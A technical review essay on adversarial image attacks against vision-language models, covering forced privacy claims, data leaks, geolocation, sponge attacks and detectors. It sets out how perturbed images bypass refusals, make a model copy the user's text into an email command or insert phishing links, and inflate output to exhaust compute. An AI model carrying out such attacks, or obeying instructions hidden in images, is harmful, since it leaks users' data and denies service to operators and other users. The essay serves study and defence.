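ImageProtector makes a model withhold details about the person in a picture. VMA can instead make a model state a name, a birthplace and a job in reply to a perturbed portrait, which Wang and colleagues count as a privacy breach. Researchers use the same term when a model passes a user's conversation to an outsider or works out from a photograph where someone lives. The attacker learns something new in those two cases but not with VMA, where he wrote the private details himself.

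### A biography the attacker wrote

The VMA test used 438 portraits from MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark built on synthetic profiles of people. The prompt describes the portrait as coming from someone else's social media and requests full privacy protection, but then requests the person's name, age and anecdotes. Without a perturbation, none of the four models gave private details about any of the portraits. The table shows how often they did so with a perturbation.

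| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 99.09% | 99.32% | 99.54% |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.38% | 98.17% | 99.54% |
| Phi3 | 95.43% | 100% | 99.32% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 70.78% | 99.54% | 99.54% |

In the published examples, the personal details came from the target output. Given an unperturbed portrait of a woman, LLaVA described her blue shirt and earrings, and DeepSeek-VL said it couldn't provide background information. Given perturbed versions, all four models replied in the same words that Amelia Kuznetsov was born in Riga and is an accomplished environmental scientist living in Copenhagen. Four models from different developers would not independently compose the same sentence about a stranger. The search would presumably have worked just as well if the target had said Lisbon instead of Riga.

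Because the judge accepted any sensitive information, real or invented, the success rates measure only how reliably VMA makes a model state a personal claim after the user has asked it to protect privacy.

A test for extraction would have to keep the answer out of the search. The researchers could have forced only an opening such as "This person's name is", as VMA does to bypass safety training, then let the model finish the sentence and compared the result with a record the search never used. Even then, a model asked about an invented person could only make up a name unless it had been trained on the profiles, and the paper mentions no such training. A real person whose captioned pictures were in the training data would be a better subject.

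The forced biography can still do harm. Someone who asks a model about a portrait on a dating site could read that the person pictured has a fraud conviction, and might believe it because the answer isn't hedged. The attacker would need to know which model the reader uses and roughly what the reader will ask.

The forced biography also breaks the model's stated privacy rule. In one example, Phi3 declined to speculate about the unperturbed portrait "as an AI committed to privacy", but gave a full name and profession for the perturbed one. A company that trains its model to decline such questions can't promise customers that the model always will.

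The details might also be true. A stalker who already knows a woman's address could make a model reveal it to anyone who asks about her picture. He could also post the address as a caption, but a platform could notice and remove a caption more easily.

### When a model gives away the user's text

An image can cause a real leak only if the model can read private information and has a way to send it out. The information may be the user's conversation, or documents and emails the application has opened for the model. It could leave through an email tool, a request to a website or a link the user clicks.

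The test by Bailey and colleagues, in which a perturbed image made LLaVA copy the user's text into an email command, comes closest to a real leak. It worked 80% of the time at a perturbation size of 4/255. The attacker doesn't know what the user will type, so he can't write the whole target output in advance. The perturbation has to make the model copy whatever text is there, so the attacker would learn something new if it succeeded.

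The test scored only the command that LLaVA wrote, and whether an email would go out depends on the application. If an application asked users to approve every outgoing email, and they approved one suspicious email in twenty, the 80% would fall to 4%. Like the group's other attacks, this one depended on full access to the model.

A user who asks about a photograph and gets an email command in reply will probably notice that something is wrong. The self-interpreting images of Zhang and colleagues avoid this by hiding an instruction that slants otherwise sensible answers. The researchers computed each image against a set of likely questions and tested it on others, so the attacker doesn't need to know the user's question. They used three open models, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Some images made the model include a web link chosen by the attacker in its answer. The link could lead the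 user to a phishing page, but it carries none of the user's text, so the attack is hard to notice but doesn't itself leak the conversation.

The same paper describes an older idea by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who forced a model to write an instruction in its first reply. A chat model's earlier replies are part of its input on every turn, so the model could follow that instruction for the rest of the conversation. They gave examples but no systematic evaluation. The user can also see the instruction in the reply.

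Agents, which use a model to operate software on a user's behalf, can leak more information, and in more ways. In their 2026 survey of protective perturbations, Zhang and colleagues call agents a stronger threat than passive image recognisers, because an agent can combine what it sees with its memory, its tools and web searches. They recommend judging a privacy method by what the agent does with a picture. The survey includes DualTAP, a 2026 method for platforms, which intercepts images on their way to an agent and makes it harder for the agent to infer sensitive attributes from them. This protects people in the images but doesn't address images that turn the agent against its user. LLaVA's 80% is a poor basis for estimating how often a deployed agent would leak data, because the agent's permissions and its handling of outgoing requests matter as much as the model.

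### What an ordinary photograph reveals

A model can also reveal something private without any perturbation, by interpreting a picture well. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (*Not Where You Think*, 2026) collected 525 outdoor photographs from around the world, leaving out famous landmarks and anything that directly named the place. Their method has the model first list clues, such as vegetation, buildings and road markings, and then narrow the location from a broad region to coordinates.

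Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.71% of the photographs within 1 km of their true location and 58.48% within 25 km. GPT-5-mini placed 16.95% and 48.38% within those distances. Locating each photograph cost less than 20 cents. Accuracy may be somewhat lower on new pictures, because 319 of the 525 photographs came from two older public collections that the models could have seen in training. Even so, a stalker with a few dozen of someone's pictures needs a model to locate only one of them accurately.

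Shi and colleagues found that broad features such as climate and terrain mostly narrow an image's location to a region, while small, distinctive details can pinpoint it. Protecting the location therefore requires hiding those details or keeping the model from using them.

According to the survey, models can also infer a person's activities, social context and sensitive attributes even when a perturbation has defeated face recognition. Location inference is easier to study because researchers can measure the error in kilometres.

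### Hiding one region: VIP

Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, let the owner mark a region of the picture and hide only that region from the model. The method relies on attention in the image encoder. The encoder updates each patch by combining information from all the patches:

new patch i = Σⱼ A(i, j) × V(j)

Here V(j) is the information patch j offers, and A(i, j) is the share of attention patch i gives to it. VIP adjusts the pixels so that, in the encoder's early layers, A(i, j) is small for every i when j is in the marked region. It also shrinks V(j) for those patches. If a neighbouring patch gives 30% of its attention to a face, and the perturbation reduces this to 1%, very little about the face reaches the later layers. The language model then describes the rest of the picture fairly normally.

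The tests used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with the main labelled object as the region. The models could recognise all the objects beforehand. VIP reduced detection by up to 98% on LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. These are old open models, and the protector had full access to their encoders. The main experiments set no perturbation budget, so the 98% isn't comparable with results at a budget of 8/255.

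VIP suits an owner who knows what to hide, such as a face or a child's school badge. It is less suited to hiding locations, since most people can't tell which kerb or lamp post identifies a street. Shi and colleagues also found that models can combine several weaker clues when the obvious one is missing.

### Hiding the place: GeoShield and ReasonBreak

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *GeoShield*, try to remove the geographical part of what a model sees and leave the rest. GPT-4o first describes the photograph without naming places, landmarks or anything else geographical. A CLIP text encoder turns this description into an embedding, which the program subtracts from the embedding of the photograph itself:

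geography ≈ embedding of the photograph − embedding of the description

A model also lists objects that might reveal the location, such as a TV tower, and a detector finds them in the photograph. The search then moves the photograph's embedding away from the geographical remainder and these objects, and towards the description. It averages over three CLIP encoders so that the effect transfers to other models. It also works on smaller sections as well as the whole photograph, because a pattern computed at CLIP's small input size weakens when enlarged.

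The perturbation budget was 8/255, and the protector had no access to the target models. The table shows the share of 1,602 Google Street View pictures that each model placed within 1 km (the right street) and 750 km (roughly the right country) of the true location.

| Model | Within 1 km, clean | Within 1 km, GeoShield | Within 750 km, clean | Within 750 km, GeoShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.3% | 1.1% | 73.4% | 17.5% |
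| GPT-4.1 | 9.1% | 1.4% | 78.0% | 20.9% |
| Claude-3.5 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 57.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.2% | 59.1% |

Random noise only lowered GPT-4o's accuracy within 1 km to 6.9%, so the computed pattern caused nearly all of the drop. Gemini-2.5 resisted the pattern much better than the other models, and the protection therefore depends heavily on which model the stalker uses.

GeoShield also changes more than the geography. The researchers used BLEU, which measures word overlap, to compare LLaVA's descriptions of the original and protected pictures. GeoShield scored 0.25, while three other methods that protected less scored 0.45 to 0.50. The subtraction may be part of the reason, because what remains includes everything the description left out, such as light and texture, as well as the clues to the location.

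According to Shi and colleagues, GeoShield mainly protects against models that guess a location directly and doesn't address step-by-step reasoning. The criticism is partly fair. The GeoShield paper reports a test on one reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, whose average error on protected pictures was 6,780 km, close to GPT-4.1's 6,868 km. But o1 is much weaker than the models that Shi and colleagues used.

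ReasonBreak, the method that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning*, introduced, is designed for reasoning models. It assumes that such a model moves from continent to country to neighbourhood, and that an error at an early step spoils the later ones. The program divides the photograph into at most 64 blocks and lists the geographical concepts in each, such as "Gothic architecture". For each block it then looks through a bank of embeddings of real pictures for one that resembles none of the concepts. If c stands for a concept and e for an embedding in the bank, it chooses

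the e with the smallest value of max over c of similarity(c, e)

Suppose a block contains a palm tree and a tiled roof. Embedding A has a similarity of 0.05 to the palm tree and 0.30 to the roof, and embedding B has 0.15 and 0.12. The program picks B because its highest similarity, 0.15, is lower than A's, 0.30. A trained network converts the chosen embedding into a perturbation for that block, in under a second per picture.

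ReasonBreak was tested on seven models using DoxBench, a set of 500 photographs from California, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. It reduced the number of correct answers by an average of 33.8% for census tracts, which are about the size of a neighbourhood, and 33.5% for census blocks, which are closer to a street. The best earlier method achieved reductions of 19.4% and 16.8%. Even with ReasonBreak, about two-thirds of the correct answers remained. For GPT-5, the reduction at block level was 29%.

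Some of these percentages probably come from very few photographs. The highest block-level figure, 58.3% on the open model InternVL, fell to 33.3% when the researchers left out the step that chooses the embedding. These percentages match 7 out of 12 and 4 out of 12.

ReasonBreak's results fit better with a model that uses several independent clues to locate a photograph than with one that follows a single chain of reasoning. Breaking one step in a chain would ruin the answer, but a model with several clues can lose one and still get the street right. ReasonBreak's failure on readable text also fits this explanation. All seven models located two of the photographs despite the perturbation, and both contained prominent text that named the place.

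Owners can't update a perturbation once other people have copied the picture. A photograph protected against GPT-4o in 2025 also has to withstand every later model. According to the survey, this is one reason why success against an unprepared adversary is weak evidence of success against a prepared one.

### Changing the clues themselves

Shi and colleagues' method, GeoShift, edits the photograph instead of adding noise. It picks a distant place that looks similar and changes a few small details to match it, while keeping the climate, vegetation and terrain. With this protection, Gemini-3-Flash placed 3.81% of photographs within 1 km of their true location, down from 25.71%, and GPT-5-mini placed 2.48%, down from 16.95%. *GeoCloak* (2026) also uses local edits, chosen with one model and tested on others.

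*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses a diffusion model to steer a picture towards a chosen false location. On a small subset of DoxBench, protection cut the share of photographs that GPT-5 placed within 1 km of the true location from 20% to between 0% and 3.33%, depending on the false location. GPT-5's median error rose from 5 km to between 32 and 79 km, but it still placed at least 90% of the pictures within 750 km. The protection would therefore usually stop someone from finding a person's house, but often not from learning which part of California the person lives in.

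Unlike faint noise, edits mislead people as well as models. People who look at a GeoShift picture see street details that were never there. That may not matter in a holiday snapshot, but it would in a photograph for an insurance claim.

### What does the attacker know afterwards?

These claimed breaches differ in whether the attacker learns anything new. A forced answer would be the same whatever the truth was, so the attacker can't learn from it. Suppose he thinks a woman is equally likely to live in either of two towns. If a model can pick the right town from her photograph 80% of the time, its answer raises his confidence in that town from 50% to 80%. If he used VMA to make the model name a town he chose, his confidence should stay at 50%.

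To test whether a conversation leak is real, researchers could put a random six-digit number in the user's text, hide it from whoever computes the perturbation, and count how often it reaches the attacker. A random guess would be right about once in a million attempts. For location leaks, they need to compare the results with the model's accuracy on unprotected pictures and the accuracy of guessing a populous city. VMA's privacy test would need true details that the target output doesn't contain.

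The question has to cover other people too, since a true address in a forced biography reaches readers who didn't have it. It also covers false beliefs, because after GeoShift a stalker may be confident that he has found the right street when it is more than 1,000 km from the real one. This protects the owner of the photograph, but it may put the people who live on that street at risk without their consent.

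## Sponge examples: images that make a model run too long

A sponge example makes a model use far more time or energy than usual. Unlike in a refusal attack, what the model writes hardly matters. The attack harms whoever runs the model and everyone waiting to use it.

### The first sponge examples

Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples in 2021 as a threat to neural networks in general. Each layer of a network passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next layer, and in many networks a large share of them are zero. Some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. According to *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2024), the 2021 method searched for inputs that make the activations as large as possible across all layers. Such inputs leave these chips fewer zeros to skip.

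This kind of attack can increase a chip's work only modestly. If 60% of the activations are normally zero, a chip that skips them does 40% of the full work, and the worst possible input can only bring that back to 100%, or 2.5 times as much. Ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip scattered zeros, according to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

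The 2021 results on text were much larger. Gu and colleagues report increases of about 30 times for language models and smaller ones for vision models, and one translator took 6 seconds instead of 1 millisecond. Fewer zero activations can't plausibly explain a factor of 6,000. The survey lists a second mechanism, the number of tokens the model has to handle, which most later attacks on vision-language models use. The 2021 figures are somewhat uncertain because a later group tried to reproduce them and failed.

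### Why writing text is the weak point

An image classifier does nearly the same calculations for every picture of a given size. A vision-language model reads the picture and the question once, and then runs again for every token it writes:

time ≈ reading time + number of tokens × time per token

Gao and colleagues found that response time and energy use rose roughly linearly with answer length in the four models they measured. Image size largely determines how long a model takes to process the image, but the length of its answer depends on when it produces the end-of-sequence token.

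If a model had a 1 in 75 chance of producing the end-of-sequence token at every step, its answers would average 75 tokens, and about one in a million would reach 1,024. If a perturbation lowered that chance to 1 in 10,000, about 90% would reach 1,024. Real probabilities vary from step to step, and the end-of-sequence token is likely after a complete sentence but unlikely in the middle of one.

A classical denial-of-service attack floods a server with requests, and operators defend against it by limiting how many requests each sender can make. Gu and colleagues point out that a sponge example gets past such limits because it is a single request of ordinary size.

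NICGSlowDown (2022), the first attack of this kind on image captioning, increased the response time of small captioning networks by up to 484%, to almost six times the original. It lowered the scores of the end-of-sequence token and of the words the network would otherwise have written. Gao and colleagues argue that this works less well on modern chat models because they usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. The same image can get a different answer each time, so there is no fixed text to steer away from.

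### Verbose Images: three ways to postpone the end

Verbose Images, the method of Gao and colleagues, has the formula for endless answers that VMA lacks, and it needs no target text. The search minimises a weighted sum of three terms, computed over the N tokens the model writes:

L₁ = the average over all positions of P(end-of-sequence token)
L₂ = the sum over all positions of KL(the model's probabilities ‖ equal probabilities)
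L₃ = −(nuclear norm of the matrix of hidden states)

The first term makes stopping less likely at every position, because nobody knows in advance where the model would stop. It has limited effect by itself. If the model still writes its usual sentence, such as "A dog is sitting on a beach.", it will tend to stop there because little is left to describe. The other two terms therefore push it away from that sentence.

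The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. L₂ is zero when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the end-of-sequence token would then have a probability of 1 in 32,000 at each step, so answers would almost always reach any ordinary length limit. In practice the search does not come close to equal probabilities, but each step in that direction makes unusual words and longer answers more likely.

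L₃ concerns the hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model holds internally for each token it has written. The program stacks them as the rows of a matrix and tries to make the rows as different from one another as possible. It measures this with the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is a smoother substitute for the rank, the number of independent rows, because rank is very hard to optimise. The nuclear norm is 1.41 for the identical rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), and 2 for the different rows (1, 0) and (0, 1).

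The researchers ran projected gradient descent for 1,000 steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on 1,000 images each from MS-COCO and ImageNet. The models were asked to describe each image in at most 512 tokens. On average, answers were 7.87 times as long as normal on MS-COCO and 8.56 times as long on ImageNet. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. The table gives the MS-COCO results.

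| Model | Tokens, original | Tokens, perturbed | Increase | Seconds, original | Seconds, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10 | 319 | 32× | 0.21 | 5.13 |
| BLIP-2 | 9 | 227 | 26× | 0.39 | 7.97 |
| InstructBLIP | 64 | 140 | 2.2× | 2.97 | 6.15 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45 | 321 | 7.1× | 10.39 | 67.14 |

The 7.87 figure is the total length of the answers to perturbed images divided by the total length of the answers to the originals. Averaging the four models' separate increases would give about 17, and neither number describes any one model well. BLIP and BLIP-2 normally write captions of about ten tokens, so their output can grow by the largest factor. InstructBLIP already wrote 64 tokens, and the attack only slightly more than doubled that.

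All three terms contribute. On BLIP-2 with MS-COCO pictures, L₁ alone produced 119 tokens, L₂ alone 140 and L₃ alone 104, compared with 227 for all three together. L₂ was stronger alone than the term aimed directly at the end-of-sequence token, which fits the idea that a model stops mostly because it has finished its sentence. Answers also grew longer with a larger perturbation budget, averaging 92 tokens at 2/255, already ten times the normal length, and 287 at 32/255.

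The longer answers are also less accurate. When BLIP described MS-COCO pictures, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture rose from 11% to 80%. A person comparing such a description with the photograph would notice the errors, but a program that stores captions without checking them would not.

### Loops, hidden tokens and video

Verbose Images lengthens an answer by making it more varied, whereas later attacks often make it repeat itself. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research finding that once a model starts repeating a phrase, the probability of repeating it again rises quickly. A loop can therefore sustain itself, while an attack that only suppresses the end-of-sequence token has to succeed at every step. Gu and colleagues describe experiments with text prompts in which LoopLLM, a method that induces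 loops, reached over 90% of the output limit, compared with about 20% for methods that only delayed the end of the output.

LingoLoop (2025) applies this to images. It traps a model in restricted, self-referential descriptions of the image, which fill the context window, the most text the model can process at once. Gu and colleagues stress that the attack reaches the limit the operator has configured but doesn't exceed it, so how much longer the answer gets depends partly on the operator. If a model normally writes 50 tokens, an attack that always reaches the limit makes the answer 10 times longer when the limit is 500 tokens and 200 times longer when it is 10,000.

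Users can easily spot a loop on the screen, so Hidden Tail makes the model give a normal visible answer and add extra tokens that the user doesn't see. These are special tokens in the model's vocabulary that chat software normally leaves out of the displayed text, but each takes the model as long to generate as a word. Zhang and colleagues describe such attacks as a way to conceal a large amount of computation. The user notices only that the reply takes a long time to finish, and may attribute the delay to a slow connection.

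Verbose-Text Induction optimises the image and the written prompt together and makes the model generate more than 10,000 tokens from one request. Controlling the prompt makes the attack stronger but limits its use, because the attacker usually has to send the request and then pay for the tokens if the service bills for them. An image that works with other people's questions can sit on a website until someone else uploads it to a model.

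VidDoS, from 2026, attacks models that answer questions about video. Computing a new perturbation for each frame would be too slow for a live stream, so the method trains one patch in advance and places it on any video. Its training objective penalises refusals and early endings, since either would keep the answer short. On three models, it increased token counts by more than 205 times, but response time by a little over 15 times.

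The gap between those two figures is informative. If writing the answer takes a share f of the normal response time, and the attack makes that part A times as long, then Gu and colleagues give the increase in the total time as

1 + f × (A − 1)

With A = 205 and a total increase of 15, f is about 0.07. This suggests that a video model normally spends around 93% of its time processing the video and 7% writing. The estimate is rough, because 205 and 15 are the largest figures reported and may come from different models.

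### An attack that sees only the answer

Most of these methods need the model's weights. VLMInferSlow doesn't, but it uses the probabilities of the output tokens, which many commercial services don't provide, and it lengthened answers by at most 128%. *ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker sees only the finished reply.

ChronoPatch places small patches on an image, keeps the ones that produce the longest replies, and combines and varies them to find better ones. A second stage makes the patches fainter while checking that the reply stays long. The patches may cover at most 5% of the image, but there is no fixed limit on how much each colour value within them can change, so the result isn't comparable with a perturbation of 8/255 spread across the whole image.

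On four open models, ChronoPatch increased response time by 48% to 293% and the graphics processor's energy use by 41% to 250%. The researchers also tested it on ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no more than 500 queries to each service. Replies were 38% to 82% longer than for unaltered pictures, and response times were 82% to 129% longer. Response times increased more than reply length, perhaps because the services did extra work that doesn't appear in the reply, or because their load varied between tests.

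These effects are real but far smaller than the white-box ones, and they take many queries to produce. If one picture takes 500 queries to make and each later use adds 82% to the work of a normal answer, the picture has to be used about 610 times before the extra work equals the work of the search. Someone who pays for his own queries would find it cheaper to send ordinary requests instead. The calculation changes if other people upload the picture, or if the attacker uses a free account and doesn't mind spending the operator's money.

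### VMA's 10,000-token test

Wang and colleagues aimed for longer outputs, using VMA to delay the end-of-sequence token until a model had written 10,000 tokens. They report that more than 70% of attempts reached this limit at a budget of 4/255. In the simplified model with a constant chance of stopping, a 70% success rate would require that chance to fall to about 1 in 28,000 per token.

The paper also reports that average response time increased by more than 200 times on DeepSeek-VL and 400 times on the other three models. Its published examples, all for one picture of a cat on a blue armchair, show smaller increases.

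| Model | Tokens, original | Seconds, original | Seconds at 10,000 tokens | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 74 | 4.27 | 906.76 | 212× |
| Phi3 | 60 | 3.76 | 535.83 | 143× |
| Qwen2-VL | 311 | 10.21 | 444.28 | 44× |
| DeepSeek-VL | 91 | 3.73 | 375.98 | 101× |

For Qwen2-VL to slow down 400 times on average at the speed in the table, its normal answers would have to take about 1.1 seconds, a ninth of the time in the example. Any attempts that stopped before 10,000 tokens would lower the average. The claim could still be right if most of the test pictures got one-sentence answers. Without evidence that they did, a range of 44 to 212 times is better supported, and it shows how strongly the slowdown depends on the length of the normal answer.

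In the examples, LLaVA and Qwen2-VL began with sensible descriptions of the room, although LLaVA added a person holding a remote control. DeepSeek-VL ended up repeating "1.", and Phi3 described the cat and the armchair before it started repeating "22". The perturbation seems to leave the start of the answer mostly intact but prevent the answer from ending.

### When a slow answer becomes an outage

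Whether a slow answer harms other users depends on how busy the system is. Suppose one machine runs LLaVA, handles one request at a time, and receives a new request every 6 seconds. Each request normally takes 4.27 seconds, so the machine is busy 71% of the time and people rarely wait long. If someone then uploads the perturbed armchair image, the answer takes 906.76 seconds at the speed in the published example, or just over 15 minutes, and the requests that arrive during that time have to wait.

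With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the same answer would take about 93 seconds, which is still 22 times as long as usual but has much milder consequences.

| | Limit of 10,000 tokens | Limit of 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the perturbed picture | 907 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Requests that arrive meanwhile | 151 | 15 |
| Time to clear the queue afterwards | 37 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Share of perturbed pictures that overloads the machine permanently | 1 in 520 | 1 in 50 |

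The last row follows from the average time per request. The machine keeps up only while that average stays below 6 seconds, and a few very long answers are enough to push it over. The lower limit makes the attack about ten times harder to sustain, but still possible. Limits also affect ordinary users. A limit of 300 tokens would have cut off Qwen2-VL's normal description of the armchair, which was 311 tokens long.

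Gu and colleagues put the general point as a condition. If a system normally takes T seconds and has to respond within D seconds, an attack that makes one stage A times slower causes a missed deadline only if

A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

where f is again that stage's share of the normal time. If an insurer's software spends 6 seconds on a photograph, 4.27 of them on the model's answer, and has to finish within 30 seconds, the answer has to become more than 6.6 times slower to cause a failure. VMA's slowdown is far above that, and so is LLaVA's with the 1,024-token limit. Most of the increases that ChronoPatch caused are below it. A doubled response time would be harmless here, though it could be serious for a system that was already close to its deadline.

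Real services usually use batching, in which the graphics processor works on many answers at once and a new request takes the place of each one that finishes. With 16 places, one endless answer blocks only a sixteenth of the capacity, so the queue in the example would mostly disappear. *Fill and Squeeze*, a paper cited by Gu and colleagues, tested this arrangement and found that longer answers alone did less damage than attacks aimed directly at the scheduling software and shared memory.

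Batching is vulnerable to long answers because the requests share memory. For each token it has read or written, the model stores intermediate results to avoid recomputing them. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, these take 32 × 2 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about half a megabyte per token. A LLaVA request with 576 visual tokens and a 74-token answer needs roughly a third of a gigabyte, while a 10,000-token answer needs over 5 gigabytes. When memory runs out, the scheduler must interrupt other users' requests and resume them later, or make new ones wait. In the *Fill and Squeeze* experiments, which attacked this memory with text requests, users waited 20 to 280 times as long for the first word of a reply.

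Even a small amount of extra work can cause long delays for an operator already near capacity. GateDrain, another attack in the survey, targets systems in which a small model on a device answers easy questions and sends uncertain ones to a larger model in the cloud. Perturbations of 8/255 raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, slightly more than doubling demand there. But the delay for the slowest 1% of other users' requests rose by a factor of 2.26 to 12.8, depending on how the requests were spaced.

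A time-out, which abandons a request after a fixed period, helps only if it also stops the model. If the software just closes the connection to the user, the processor may go on writing an answer nobody will receive, and a user who tries again adds a second request. Stopping the model protects the machine but leaves the user with a partial answer or none. Gu and colleagues describe a simulated production system, built from several models, in which the standard safeguards left the operator to either process only 0.006 inputs per second, down from 0.578, or discard 96.7% of the data.

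Heavy demand can cause the same failures without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues point to the launch of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, when users rushed in and answers took more computation than expected, which used up the available computing power and disrupted the service.

### Who pays for the extra tokens

Sponge examples sometimes raise the cost of a service without slowing it down. At $10 per million output tokens, LLaVA's 74-token answer would cost less than a tenth of a cent and the 10,000-token version 10 cents. A shop that sends 50,000 customer photographs a month to such a service would pay $37 if none were perturbed and about $87 if 1% were. The service would keep working normally, so a monitor that only looks for delays could miss the attack. A Hidden Tail picture would also leave nothing unusual in the replies the shop's staff read.

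Each picture adds only modestly to electricity use. For MiniGPT-4, Verbose Images raised the energy used per picture from about 330 to 2,113 joules (0.6 watt-hours). A few such pictures matter little to a data centre, but they could matter on a phone or robot that runs the model on its own battery.

| How the model runs | Who pays for the extra tokens |
|---|---|
| On the user's own computer | The user, in time and electricity |
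| Through a service that bills by the token | The customer, who may not have made the picture |
| Through a free or flat-rate service | The operator, and other users if they have to wait |

### Could a sponge protect a picture?

Someone who wants to protect pictures could try to use these long running times as a deterrent. A snooper who has to wait 15 minutes for each portrait might give up on a large collection. Neither Wang and colleagues nor ImageProtector uses output inflation this way. In the Van Gogh test, one protected painting made LLaVA repeat a nonsense word, which probably took longer than a normal description, but the test didn't measure time.

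A snooper who downloads an open model can shorten the delay that sponge images cause by lowering the model's output limit. On one machine, LLaVA would need about 36 minutes to describe 500 unprotected portraits, and more than five days if every portrait had the same effect as the armchair picture. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the protected portraits would take 13 hours, and with a limit of 100 tokens, about 75 minutes. Batching would reduce these times further.

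The snooper might not lose any information by setting a shorter limit, because the sponge answers in VMA's examples begin with a description of the picture. If he wants to know where a photograph was taken, he can ask for one sentence and stop the model there. A refusal, by contrast, withholds the description from the start. To protect anything, a sponge would have to make the model produce nonsense first, and the protection would then come from the nonsense rather than the length of the answer.

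Sponge images would also harm the wrong people, including the blind follower who relies on an app to describe the photographer's pictures. He would wait longer or pay more, and an app that runs the model on his phone would drain the battery. If he uses a free service, its operator would pay for the extra computation, and other people in the same queue would wait longer. A company that took the pictures without permission could reduce its losses by changing one setting. Small operators and private users would probably lose the most, because they are less likely to have set a strict limit.

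The photographer also needs computing power to perturb a picture, since each of the 1,000 rounds in a search like the one for Verbose Images involves running the model on a long answer and computing gradients through it. If the perturbation transferred to other models as poorly as VMA's do, most of them would still describe her picture at the normal speed.

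## What defenders can detect

A picture's pixels can help a service detect that someone perturbed it, and running the model on the picture can show some of the effects. The file does not show who applied the perturbation or why. If a photographer and a saboteur run the same program on the same portrait with the same settings, they get the same file, so any test of the file alone must give both the same result.

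### Detectors and informed attackers

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors of adversarial perturbations on image classifiers and evaded all ten. Several groups had built such detectors by 2017 because noticing a perturbation seemed easier than resisting one, as the defender doesn't have to recover the right answer.

The results depended on what the attacker knew. One detector was a classifier retrained with an additional label, "adversarial". On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the images from an attacker who was unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner changed the search so that the classifier had to label the image as the wrong digit rather than as adversarial. This worked every time, and the average distance between the altered digit and the original rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. On small colour photographs, even when the attacker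 was unaware of them, this detector and a similar one had to flag 40% of the clean pictures to catch 70% of the perturbed ones.

Even if the detector was secret, an attacker who knew how the defender had trained it could train a substitute on other data, find examples that evaded the substitute, and rely on them to evade the real detector too. Carlini and Wagner also found that attacks using the obvious objective often failed where a better objective succeeded, so a detector that withstands its inventors' attacks may still be weak.

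Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a mathematical reason to doubt claims about detection. He defines a detector as a classifier that can either label a picture or reject it. The detector is robust at a distance ε if it labels the clean picture correctly and, for every picture within ε of the clean one, either gives the correct label or rejects.

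A detector that is robust at 8/255 yields a classifier that is robust at 4/255. If someone perturbs a picture by at most 4/255 and the detector rejects the result, the classifier searches all the pictures within 4/255 of that result for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label the detector gives it. The search always succeeds because the clean original is among those pictures. The label is correct because every picture in the search is within 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 of the original.

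The search would take far too long to be practical, but the result is useful for checking published claims. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, would imply a classifier with 90% at 4/255, but the best known classifier had about 79%. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. He argues that the slowness of the implied classifiers doesn't make these claims more believable, because robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power.

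The theorem is about labels, but it also covers a vision-language model that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a phone's screen has a crack. It concerns attackers who can search for the worst image within the perturbation budget, so a detector can still work well against people who use a known tool without adapting it.

### Detectors for vision-language models

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector for CLIP-style models, which match pictures with text but don't write answers. The detector compares a picture's embedding with those of a fixed set of general phrases and summarises the similarities in 43 numbers, some of which measure how much the similarities change when the picture is slightly shifted or blurred. A small neural network uses these numbers to classify the picture as perturbed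 or unperturbed.

At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean pictures, the detector caught 92.85% of CIFAR-10 pictures perturbed with projected gradient descent. Its ROC-AUC, the chance that a random perturbed picture scores higher than a random clean one, was 98.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. The ROC-AUC fell to 82.4% when the attack also optimised against the detector. If the scores of clean and perturbed pictures follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to catching only about 37% of perturbed pictures at the same false-alarm rate. The same assumption gives 93% for the attack that ignored the detector, close to the measured rate. The detector still did better than four older methods, whose ROC-AUC against this kind of attack was between 68% and 74%.

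*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) describes a defense for models that write text. The program makes ten altered copies of each picture, using large crops, masked pixels, blur and JPEG compression, and compares each copy's embedding with the original's. If the average similarity is high enough, the program treats the picture as clean and lets the model answer normally. This check takes about a tenth of a second. Otherwise, the model describes the original and all ten copies, and the program checks whether the descriptions agree. If they differ too much, a larger language model combines them into one description.

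| Detector and setting | Clean pictures flagged | Perturbed pictures caught | Attack optimised against the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 92.85% | No |
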